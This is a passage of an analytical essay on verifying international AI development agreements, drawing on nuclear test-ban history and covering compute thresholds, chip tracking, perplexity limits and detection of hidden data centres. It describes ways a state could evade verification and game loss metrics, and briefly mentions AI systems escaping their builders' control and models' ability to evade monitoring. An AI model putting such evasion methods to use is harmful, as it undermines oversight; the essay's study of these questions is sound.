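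Even so, Yeaw responded to the alleged test by saying that the United States was ready to carry out low-yield tests of its own, according to AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026). Testing in return would restore formal equality, but unlike Fred Iklé's extra missiles, it would probably increase the violator's gain, the opposite of what Paul Nitze's definition required. Countries have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, over half of them American, while China is known to have conducted 45, so China has more to learn from new tests than the United States does. The threat might still deter China, but only if Beijing believes that Washington would carry it out to its own disadvantage.

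Eight months after the accusation, the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) noted that nobody had independently confirmed the charges against either country. The US government has been trying to get better at recognising muffled tests. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes an October 2023 experiment in which scientists detonated 16.3 tonnes of chemical explosives in an underground chamber in Nevada. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reported another such blast in October. Such results could narrow the range in the table above, though they will come from tests in American rock.

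### Verification as a political settlement

In *The Politics of Verification* (1999), as Daley summarises it, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher concluded from the history of test ban talks that the ability to monitor does not determine what counts as adequate verification. The limits of instruments, the difficulty and expense of evasion, and the rate of false alarms all restrict what a reasonable person can claim. Within those restrictions, politicians decide how much risk to tolerate, and some exploit real uncertainty to get the result they want. In the debate over decoupling, opponents of a ban stressed the most generous assumptions about what a tester could hide, while supporters stressed how difficult decoupling would be.

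Demands for verification did not ease as instruments improved, as they should have if technology determined how much verification was enough. In 1963 the Kennedy administration would have accepted a ban with seven inspections a year and seismographs that often could not distinguish explosions from earthquakes. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty with a worldwide network of sensors, still under construction, and a right to request inspections. This is good evidence for Gallagher, but it compares a president with a legislature, and many people in Washington doubted that the Senate of 1963 would have accepted seven inspections either.

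Better instruments have changed what people argue about. In 1963 the dispute was over tremors that might have been explosions of several kilotons, and in 2026 it is over yields of hundreds of tonnes or less. A reasonable person can therefore claim much less than before, and Gallagher's thesis applies to a much smaller range of yields. Agreement has not become noticeably easier, though, because opponents shifted their objections to smaller explosions as the instruments improved.

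Some of what looks like politics may also be honest disagreement about weapons. How much a 300-tonne test helps a designer is a question of physics, even if the people who know most about it cannot publish their reasons. The American compliance report of April 2025 did not mention Chinese tests, but in February 2026 DiNanno described one as a fact. The change could reflect new analysis or a president's wish to resume testing. Gallagher's thesis fits either explanation, which makes it hard to disprove.

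The thesis is more useful as a warning that better sensors can answer only some objections. SIPRI cites an analysis of the Reagan administration's refusal to negotiate a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Officials publicly argued that nobody could verify such a ban, but many of them opposed the ban itself, so more monitoring would not have won them over. Lugar's objections were specific enough that better monitoring and an agreed definition could have met at least some of them.

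Monitoring at the test sites would help detect the smallest explosions, but it requires the consent of the country being monitored. The National Research Council thought agreements to open test sites could ease worries about yields up to about a tonne, for which distant sensors are useless. The Arms Control Association and other groups proposed such measures in 2005, and some governments dismissed them as premature. In 2026 the United States called on China to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the ones it permits near its own site in Nevada, the Star Tribune reported. In October, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had first suggested visits in meetings that year, and that the two sides had discussed American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents.

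## What would count as a significant violation of an AI agreement

No treaty limits how capable an AI system a state may build, so governments have never had to decide how large a breach would matter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) examines how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with such a treaty. Scher and Thiergart wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development.

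An AI agreement might guard against two dangers. One is that a state secretly builds better AI than its rivals and uses it for cyberattacks, weapons design or economic gain. The other is that somebody builds a system people cannot control, which would endanger everyone, including its builders. A country can offset a rival's advantage by strengthening itself, as the United States planned to do by loading more warheads onto its missiles, but this doesn't work against an uncontrolled system.

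In both cases a threshold needs a unit, such as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that specialised chips perform to train a model. Developers usually train a large language model in two stages, and training compute includes both. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems or writing code, and the developer's software rewards good answers.

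### Four things to count

Training compute is the most common proposed measure. The parties can write a number into the treaty in advance, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. But MIRI's *Summary* of the 2024 report calls training compute a useful, though imperfect, proxy for capability, and recent evidence has made it look less reliable. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site. Anthropic had treated 10²⁶ as a starting point for regulation when it supported a California AI law, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵.

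*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute, because a cheater might need far fewer chips than the agreements' designers assumed. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that McCandlish had said "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest models may have used more. Even so, the disclosure shows that a limit of 10²⁶ would miss some very capable models.

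A treaty could instead count advanced chips and require states to keep them at listed sites. Chips are physical objects from a narrow supply chain, so they are the closest thing in AI to missiles and launchers. A listing rule also makes some breaches easy to recognise, since any cluster of chips at an unlisted site is a violation whatever it is doing. But most chips that can run a finished model for customers can also train a new one, so a country may hold everything it needs for a forbidden training run without breaking any limit on chips. Scher and Thiergart add that a cheater could spread one run over several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each, which makes it risky to exempt small sites.

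Measured capability is closer to what governments worry about. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A limit based on such a score would count every source of improvement, including better training methods. Its main weakness is that nobody can test a model until it exists, and by then the violation has already happened. Tests are also imprecise. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of about 151.5 to 158.4, so under a limit of 155 nobody could have said whether it complied. A state could also submit a weaker model for testing and keep the better one.

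Finally, a treaty could prohibit certain research, such as work on more efficient training methods or on AI systems that do AI research themselves. This would address sources of progress that a limit on compute doesn't. But analysts couldn't express a violation as a quantity, and they would have to judge a set of notes or a small experiment by its content. Commercial secrecy would also make it hard to find out how much such research has achieved. The evaluation group METR had unusually good access when it examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)).

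Monitoring compute and chips is most useful for finding activity that a state has not declared, while capability tests work only on models that a state hands over. An agreement would probably need both, much as New START relied on satellites and inspectors.

### How many chips a forbidden run needs

The two physical units are connected by a simple formula:

chips needed = compute threshold ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

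Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves in practice. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which were common in AI data centres in 2026, can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision developers often use for training. At 40 per cent utilisation, one chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, or about 7.8 × 10²¹ over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds).

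MIRI researchers published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. One chip can perform about 7.8 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so a run at the limit would take about 130 chips for that long. Each chip draws about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, so together they would draw about 0.26 megawatts. The largest known AI data centres in 2026 draw about a gigawatt, enough for some 500,000 of these chips.

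| Limit on training compute | Chips for a 90-day run | Power | Time for a one-gigawatt site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (MIRI's draft treaty) | 130 | 0.26 MW | 33 minutes |
| 10²⁵ (Anthropic's recommendation for regulation) | 1,290 | 2.6 MW | 5.6 hours |
| 10²⁶ (Anthropic's earlier starting point) | 12,900 | 26 MW | 2.3 days |

The last column is a best case, because developers could not easily split a small run among half a million chips. The chip numbers would double if utilisation were only 20 per cent, and fall to about a quarter if the cheater took a year instead of 90 days. Under MIRI's limit, a cheater who took a year would need only about 32 chips, which fit in half of one modern server rack.

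The draft treaty would also limit chips, requiring owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's older H100 chips in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s, at about 10¹⁵ operations per second each and the same 40 per cent utilisation, would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The two limits therefore work fairly well together against a cheater with one small cluster. Ten such clusters could finish in six months if they could exchange data fast enough, so advances in distributed training worry Scher and Thiergart.

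Inspectors would also need accurate accounts of computing at legal sites, because at the largest data centres a small error could conceal a series of violations. On the same figures, a gigawatt site has about 1.08 billion chip-hours in 90 days, a chip-hour being one chip working for one hour. If its operators could not account for 1 per cent, the missing 10.8 million chip-hours would amount to 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times a limit of 10²⁵ and 39 times MIRI's limit. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty at plants that extract plutonium.

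### When the same limit allows more

A fixed limit on compute allows more capable systems over time, because developers keep finding training methods that need fewer operations. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A system that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four. A few months after that, a state could build it without violating MIRI's limit.

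The same size of violation becomes more serious as algorithms improve. A hidden run of 10²⁵ operations might be harmless in the first year of a treaty but produce a dangerous system in the fifth. The parties could keep lowering the limit, and MIRI accepts that states will have to adjust which chips they count to keep up with better algorithms. But each cut brings more ordinary hardware under inspection. If the limit were 10²³ operations, 13 chips could reach it in 90 days.

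Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In an invented example, a method that saves 10 per cent of the compute at 10²⁰ operations saves 75 per cent at 10²⁵. If this is common, a state confined to small runs could not take full advantage of such methods and would have trouble discovering which of them work. A low limit on compute would then slow progress in algorithms as well, and the two-thirds a year assumed above would be too fast for a world that kept to the treaty.

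Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that developers who can't use better methods will still look for them, and that the unused methods will pile up into an "overhang". Someone could steal these methods, or a developer who decided to break the limit could use them to catch up very quickly. In arms control terms, an overhang is a stock for breakout, like the stored American warheads that worried Russia. A treaty that capped training runs but left research free would let every party build up that stock legally, so a run that broke the limit after five years would add far more capability than one of the same size in the first year.

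Developers can also make a model more capable without a new pretraining run by giving it further reinforcement learning, connecting it to better tools, or letting it use more computing time on each answer. The last two involve no training. Scher and Thiergart concentrated on pretraining but acknowledged that future agreements might need to cover the later stages. In late 2026 the two leading American AI companies disagreed publicly, mainly about how much those stages matter.

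### OpenAI's yardstick and Anthropic's reply

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers measure their progress by perplexity. Perplexity indicates how well a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Its pretraining loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave the token that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

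Pachocki wanted developers to adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI published its own scores for the first time, as the logarithm of perplexity, which is the same as the loss. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, the scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, released in 2022, to under 0.8 for its newest models.

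Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people, may exceed human capabilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The post therefore gave a unit of measurement but none of the four parts of the American verification standard.

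A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on compute. It would still apply if a developer found a way to train an equally good model with a third of the operations, because the compute figure would fall but the perplexity score would not change. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR researcher, speaking in a personal capacity, who argued that the weakness McCandlish described in compute thresholds was a reason to measure what training produces.

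The published scores also show how quickly a company could reach a perplexity limit. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to OpenAI's scores and found that they fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and have fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. At the old rate, a company would have taken more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below its current score, but at the new rate it would take less than four months.

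Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with the company's own loss figures and three objections to a limit based on loss (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90, but on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Three successive Claude Sonnet models also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 (Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). In OpenAI's figures, the pretraining score barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

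This is a decisive objection to using loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and had listed progress outside pretraining as one of the problems. By then, the two scientists disagreed mostly about which other measurements to use and how much weight to give loss alongside them.

The second objection is that companies could game the measure. Companies usually game a test to make their models look better, but a company facing a limit on loss would want its model to look worse, which is easier. Larsen and colleagues gave the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero makes its loss infinite, although the model may be very capable.

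A company could also game the measure more subtly, by training its model to give one token in every hundred a probability about 22,000 times too low. Since the natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, the average loss would rise by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. That would cancel about half of OpenAI's improvement since GPT-3.5, if OpenAI uses natural logarithms. The company would know which tokens it had distorted and could correct for them whenever it used the model. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would probably notice the crudest tricks if they could read the training code and data and briefly retrain a model to bring out hidden abilities. They are less sure that anyone could define gaming precisely, since a company might change its training objective for innocent reasons. The same difficulty arose over coded telemetry under SALT II.

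Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to teach models behaviour their developers did not intend. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, adds that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the limit could make AI more dangerous even with every company complying. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's concern that companies could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

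Kaplan proposed tracking three things in addition to loss: the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results. These measure danger better than loss does, but they are harder to check. The 6.5-point gap between o1 and o3 on the index is about as wide as Epoch AI's range of uncertainty for Gemini 3 Pro. METR, an outside group, examined how much AI is speeding up AI research, and its report was redacted.

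Larsen and colleagues still thought a perplexity limit would be worth having, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance and the industry amended the rule as problems appeared. That seems fair for companies that have agreed to cooperate, but it would not be enough for rival governments, because a state that trained a model in secret would not report its perplexity.

### Whether the double bind holds

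Brown's double bind works only if monitors would reliably detect, in time, any violation large enough to matter. In the nuclear case, a violation had to be large to matter because both sides had thousands of warheads, so a few hundred more made little difference, and both had submarines that could retaliate whatever the other side hid.

Nuclear weapons still protect the countries that have them, because a rival with better AI could not safely attack unless it also learned to find their submarines or stop their missiles. But most countries have no nuclear weapons, and those weapons do not protect a country from falling behind economically, from cyberattacks that fall short of war, or from an AI system that its own makers cannot control.

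Unlike an extra warhead, a more capable AI model can help design its successor, so an early gain might grow. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that reinforcement learning on existing pretrained models could produce an AI better than any human researcher, which could then build still more capable systems despite a limit on pretraining. On this view, a modest lead could become lasting and decisive.

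Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the opposing view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that the effects of AI depend on how fast people and institutions adopt it, which takes years or decades even when the technology advances quickly. Leads also tend to erode, because rivals can copy methods, hire away researchers or steal models. If this is right, a state that cheated would have a better model, but its rivals would be catching up while its army and industry were still learning to use it.

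Each view implies a value of S. Suppose again that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, so that everyone who respects the limit makes a year's progress for each threefold gain in efficiency. A hidden run of C operations under a limit of L then puts the cheater ahead by

lead in years = log(C/L) ÷ log 3

A run at twice the limit gains the violator about seven and a half months, and a run at ten times the limit gains just over two years.

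Suppose also that a lead becomes decisive once it reaches two years. If leads double every six months because AI speeds up AI research, a lead grows 16-fold in two years, so a starting lead of one and a half months is enough. If leads halve every six months, a cheater needs a two-year lead at the start and would have to use it quickly.

| | Leads double every six months | Leads halve every six months |
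|---|---|---|
| Smallest starting lead that matters | 1.5 months | 24 months |
| Size of the hidden run | 1.15 times the limit | 9 times the limit |
| Chips for 90 days, with a limit of 10²⁵ | 1,480 | 11,600 |
| Power | 3 MW | 23 MW |

The rates are invented and the two-year mark is arbitrary, but the contrast between the columns doesn't depend much on the exact figures, because the first view always puts S just above the limit. A government that holds this view can't dismiss any training run over the limit as marginal, and its position is close to that of the test ban critics who wanted to detect every explosion. A government that holds the second view can tolerate runs several times over the limit and could accept an argument like Brown's.

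The table is probably too lenient even for the first view. It counts only the advantage from a larger pretraining run, but o3 gained 22 points over GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. If further training of a legal model is enough to produce an automated researcher, a cheater may not need an illegal pretraining run at all, and then no limit on pretraining compute corresponds to S. The assumption that leads double also needs evidence. The best evidence would be measurements of how much AI is speeding up research inside the companies, but Anthropic redacted its measurements.

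The second view is incomplete. Slow adoption limits what a state can gain across a whole economy, but a government could use a model for cyberattacks without waiting for its factories or hospitals to change. Slow adoption also does not protect against a system that escapes control. That danger does not depend on one state's lead over another, so S is the compute at which a model becomes hard to control, which nobody knows. A cautious government would treat any run over the limit as significant until it knew more. It also could not rely on the double bind to deter cheating, because the cheater might sincerely believe that its system was safe and that the gain was worth having.

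Suppose monitors could reliably find hidden clusters only if they had 5,000 chips or more. A cheater with just under 5,000 chips could train at about 3.9 times a limit of 10²⁵ in 90 days. That is well above S on the first view, so the double bind fails. On the second view it is below S, and the double bind seems to hold. But if the cheater kept going, the same chips would reach nine times the limit after about seven months and nearly 16 times after a year. The threshold for an AI agreement therefore needs to account for how long a hidden cluster could run before somebody finds it, as well as how many chips it has, even for a government that expects leads to erode.

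## Detecting and answering an AI violation in time

A hidden cluster's progress depends on how soon monitors find it and how soon governments act. As with missiles and nuclear material, detection, confirmation, decision and response must fit within T, the time a violation takes to give the violator a usable advantage. For a secret AI project, T covers acquiring chips, preparing a site, training the model, copying it and putting it to use.

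### From chips to copies

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to trace. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, calls computing power one of the most promising places to check what AI developers are doing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only three companies make the memory that advanced AI chips need, and that TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all the processors. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from a handful of factories.

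That does not help with chips a state already owns or has smuggled. According to *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), an announcement from the Washington think tank CNAS, smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. A training run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 3,200 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, at 40 per cent utilisation. If the smuggled chips were all H100s, smuggling at the median rate would supply that many in just over a week, and at the lowest rate in about four months.

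Next, a violator needs a site. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI finds American data centres using land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and pictures of cooling equipment. A secret project would not apply for permits in its own name, but it would still have to remove its heat. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. The chillers for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. A small project can also use an existing building, which shortens this stage and leaves satellites no construction to photograph.

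Training takes weeks or months, draws steady power and occupies skilled staff, some of whom might reveal it. But from outside the data centre, it looks much like running a finished model for customers. Scher and Thiergart thought that even measuring power use inside the data centre would probably not reliably distinguish the two if the owner was trying to deceive.

A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, fills about 70 gigabytes at one byte each, and an ordinary one-gigabit line can copy it in under ten minutes. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that the same file would take more than three years to leave through a connection of five kilobits per second. Limiting the connections of a declared site could therefore lengthen the copying stage from minutes to years, if guards also stopped people from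 carrying storage drives out, but it would not help at a site nobody knows about.

### Why detection after training comes too late

A hidden missile remains a physical object that its owner has to store, maintain and guard. A country that discovers it late can still demand that inspectors watch the missile's destruction, or build one of its own before anyone fires the hidden one.

A trained model is a file that its builders can copy. Once they have sent copies elsewhere, closing the original site no longer removes the model, and no inspector could confirm that the last copy was gone. Its builders can also use it as soon as it is finished, for example to find weaknesses in foreign computer networks or to help design its successor. Daley writes that a system that detects a forbidden run only after the builders have trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning".

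This is a little too strong for a state worried only about a rival's lead. Copies need chips to run on, so a violator with 1,000 chips can run only a limited number, and monitors who find the chips can still limit the damage. An honest state with large data centres might also train an equally good model within weeks. Neither point helps if the danger is a system that its own builders cannot control, because one running copy might be enough to cause a disaster.

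### Small clusters are slow, large ones are visible

The table shows how long hidden clusters of different sizes would take to break a limit of 10²⁵ operations by a margin that matters. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer Blackwell chip counts as about two and a half. The smallest run that matters is 1.15 times the limit for a government that expects leads in AI to double every six months, and nine times the limit for one that expects them to halve in that time. Each cluster uses all its chips on one run, at 40 per cent utilisation.

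| Hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | Power | Time to 1.15 times the limit | Time to 9 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 11 months | 7 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 33 days | 260 days |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 days | 26 days |

Satellite detection works well only in the lower half of the table. Koopmanschap and Barten report a test of Joshua Clymer's software for finding data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Power records also become less useful at about that size, because millions of ordinary commercial customers use as much electricity as 100 chips do.

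The test used sites whose owners were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if owners do try, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although sites at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They also warn that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of public data and that intelligence agencies may do better.

A government that expects AI leads to grow has the harder problem, because a cluster of 1,000 chips would matter to it within a year and no method in the open literature reliably finds one. A government that expects leads to erode can ignore that cluster, but it has only 26 days to act once a 100,000-chip site starts work, so it would have to find the site during construction.

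Breakout at a declared site is faster still. At best, a gigawatt data centre could complete 9 × 10²⁵ operations in about two days. Even perfect detection would leave most governments too little time to respond, so the treaty has to slow breakout in advance, just as limits on stocks of nuclear material slow a nuclear breakout. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train one model together, and the change would need only minor modifications to existing technology. As a last resort, Koopmanschap and Barten suggest cutting power to the whole site from a single point, but the government whose compliance is in question normally controls the switch.

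### How much could stay hidden

Published estimates mostly cover how many chips could escape notice, and rarely how long they could do so. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, though it had located the buildings for only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

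*AI 2040*, a scenario that the American research group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, imagines the United States and China agreeing to slow down AI development and check each other. According to Hamamoto's summary, *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), companies with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare their chips first. After a year, the declarations cover every company that owns more than 0.001 per cent of the world's AI computing power, by then about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Investigators cannot trace about 1 per cent of chip sales. Satellite images help them find half of those chips, and the two governments offer cash and amnesty for the rest.

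By those figures, the half per cent still missing amounts to 1.4 million H100-equivalents. If one state held them all and could make them work together, which is unlikely, they could perform nine times a limit of 10²⁵ operations in under two days. The scenario's modellers estimate that China, if it began a year ahead and acted competently, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 per cent range) without giving Washington *unambiguous* evidence. Ambiguous evidence might come much sooner.

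Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, nevertheless report the view that smuggled chips are a fairly minor concern. On this view, a covert project could not keep pace with the open ones, because about 99 per cent of AI computing power sits in large data centres that their owners can declare. This is plausible if the legal projects keep growing, as they do in the scenario. Under a low fixed limit, the same hidden chips would far exceed anything a legal developer could use for training, just as 200 hidden warheads matter far more beside 100 legal ones than beside 6,000.

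### Methods ready now and methods still to build

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, collected ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres. They wanted "early" and "reliable" warnings, meaning that a violation would very probably be detected before it brought any meaningful advantage. The methods ranged from satellites and customs records, which a state can use alone, to chips that report their own misuse. They judged that no single method was foolproof and recommended combining them to cover each other's gaps, but gave no probabilities of detection.

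Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, organised the combination into six largely independent layers:

- security features inside the chips
- taps on the cables between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They thought any one of these, fully built, could verify compliance by itself. They were considering projects that use thousands of chips for months, so a run just above the limit in MIRI's draft treaty would be too small to be in scope. They also found that a state could probably get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until researchers had made substantial progress. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence need much less preparation.

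If each layer independently had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a hidden project, six layers would have an 88 per cent chance of exposing it, and the three available now would have a 66 per cent chance. But a small, loyal and isolated team could defeat all three at once, since each depends on somebody talking or being careless. If there were a 25 per cent chance that the violator had such a team, the three layers' chance of exposing the project would fall from 66 to 49 per cent.

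In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers could spread training over many small sites at little cost, algorithms would improve quickly, armies and spies would use AI for secret work, and treaties might have to cover that work. Under these assumptions, they judged rules on computing in data centres unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. That effort would include special-purpose monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides had checked and trusted, where they could test each other's claims without seeing each other's secrets. The researchers answered only "maybe" to whether states could, even after those five years, verify an agreement on detecting and responding to AI emergencies.

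Some of this hardware has reached the prototype stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a device that would use passive splitters in the optical fibres to record all data entering and leaving a cluster, and estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. The hardware firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* that it is building a pilot system on one rack of Nvidia chips. The system taps the network and repeats some of the computations to check whether they match what the owner declared. This is still far from verifying a site with half a million chips whose owner wants to cheat.

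Inspectors could start much sooner. Scher and Thiergart pointed out that, if the host lets them in, inspectors can count chips and install cameras, doing by hand much of what the hardware would later do remotely. They also advised governments to track chips instead of hunting for secret buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that tracking new chips is feasible, but argue that detecting hidden capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. The two positions are compatible, because tracking prevents the hidden stock from growing, but chips missed in the first count remain a problem until they wear out or somebody finds them.

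Research is harder to watch than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which catalogues 28 mechanisms for checking a ban on certain AI research, cites a finding that developers of two leading models needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the new methods they used. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. Proving that a method works in a large model takes many more chips, so the research would be easier to notice at that point.

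Scher ranks whistleblowers and intelligence as the best tools against covert projects. The people who can advance the most capable AI probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough to interview. Scher suggests asylum for informants' families and rewards modelled on a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. As AI systems take over more of the research, though, a secret project will need fewer people, so the methods that work now will have fewer potential informants to rely on. The chip-based layers of verification would have to be ready by then.

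### Access, espionage and doubt

Most of the missing methods need the consent of the state they would monitor. Daley's 2026 essay explains why that consent may become harder to get as monitoring improves. It considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. The agreement gives each side only a warning of what the other is doing and does not cap capability.

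Even this requires inspectors to learn how many chips a site has, how they connect and how busy they are. The same facts reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, and which sites do military work. Daley borrows a comparison between missile silos and fermenters from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A silo has one use and is separate from civilian industry, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon inside a factory full of trade secrets. A large AI cluster is easy to see, like a silo, but has many uses, like a fermenter.

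According to Daley, fear of espionage then sets off a loop. The monitored state restricts access, so the other side cannot be sure that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more intrusive monitoring and increases the fear of espionage. Better analysis does not break the loop, because software that can recognise a forbidden run in a stream of harmless data can also extract secrets from it. The monitored state must also consider what future systems might learn from records its rival keeps today.

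The history of nuclear arms control suggests that inspections can also build support for more inspections. Fifteen years of START inspections made officials on both sides keener to continue. But those inspectors counted objects whose general design was no great secret, at missile bases that did not also contain a country's most valuable commercial research. In this respect, AI verification looks more like verification of chemical or biological weapons bans, where inspections can also expose commercial secrets.

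Daley proposes three ways to slow the loop. Designers should make monitoring "filterable", so that the inspected party can check what information left the site and that inspectors kept nothing else. Panels that both sides trust should test claims about evasion and publish how uncertain those claims are, so that opponents cannot treat every imaginable trick as proof that verification is hopeless. Joint technical trials should begin before negotiators commit to positions. Seismologists spent two decades on such trials before the nuclear test ban, and Daley thinks that would be too slow for AI.

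The proposals are sensible, and Daley admits their limits. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but this is far from protecting a whole system against a hostile government, and no filter limits what intelligence agencies learn by other means. The argument also assumes that both sides value warning. Daley thinks this is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent, because a side that expects to keep its lead has little reason to reveal anything. A government that believes leads grow would therefore need the strictest monitoring but would also find it hardest to get.

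### Which responses are fast enough

In 1961 Fred Iklé asked what happens after a violation is detected, and that question is still open for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten leave responses to violations out of their analysis, and Wasil and colleagues list them as a subject for future research.

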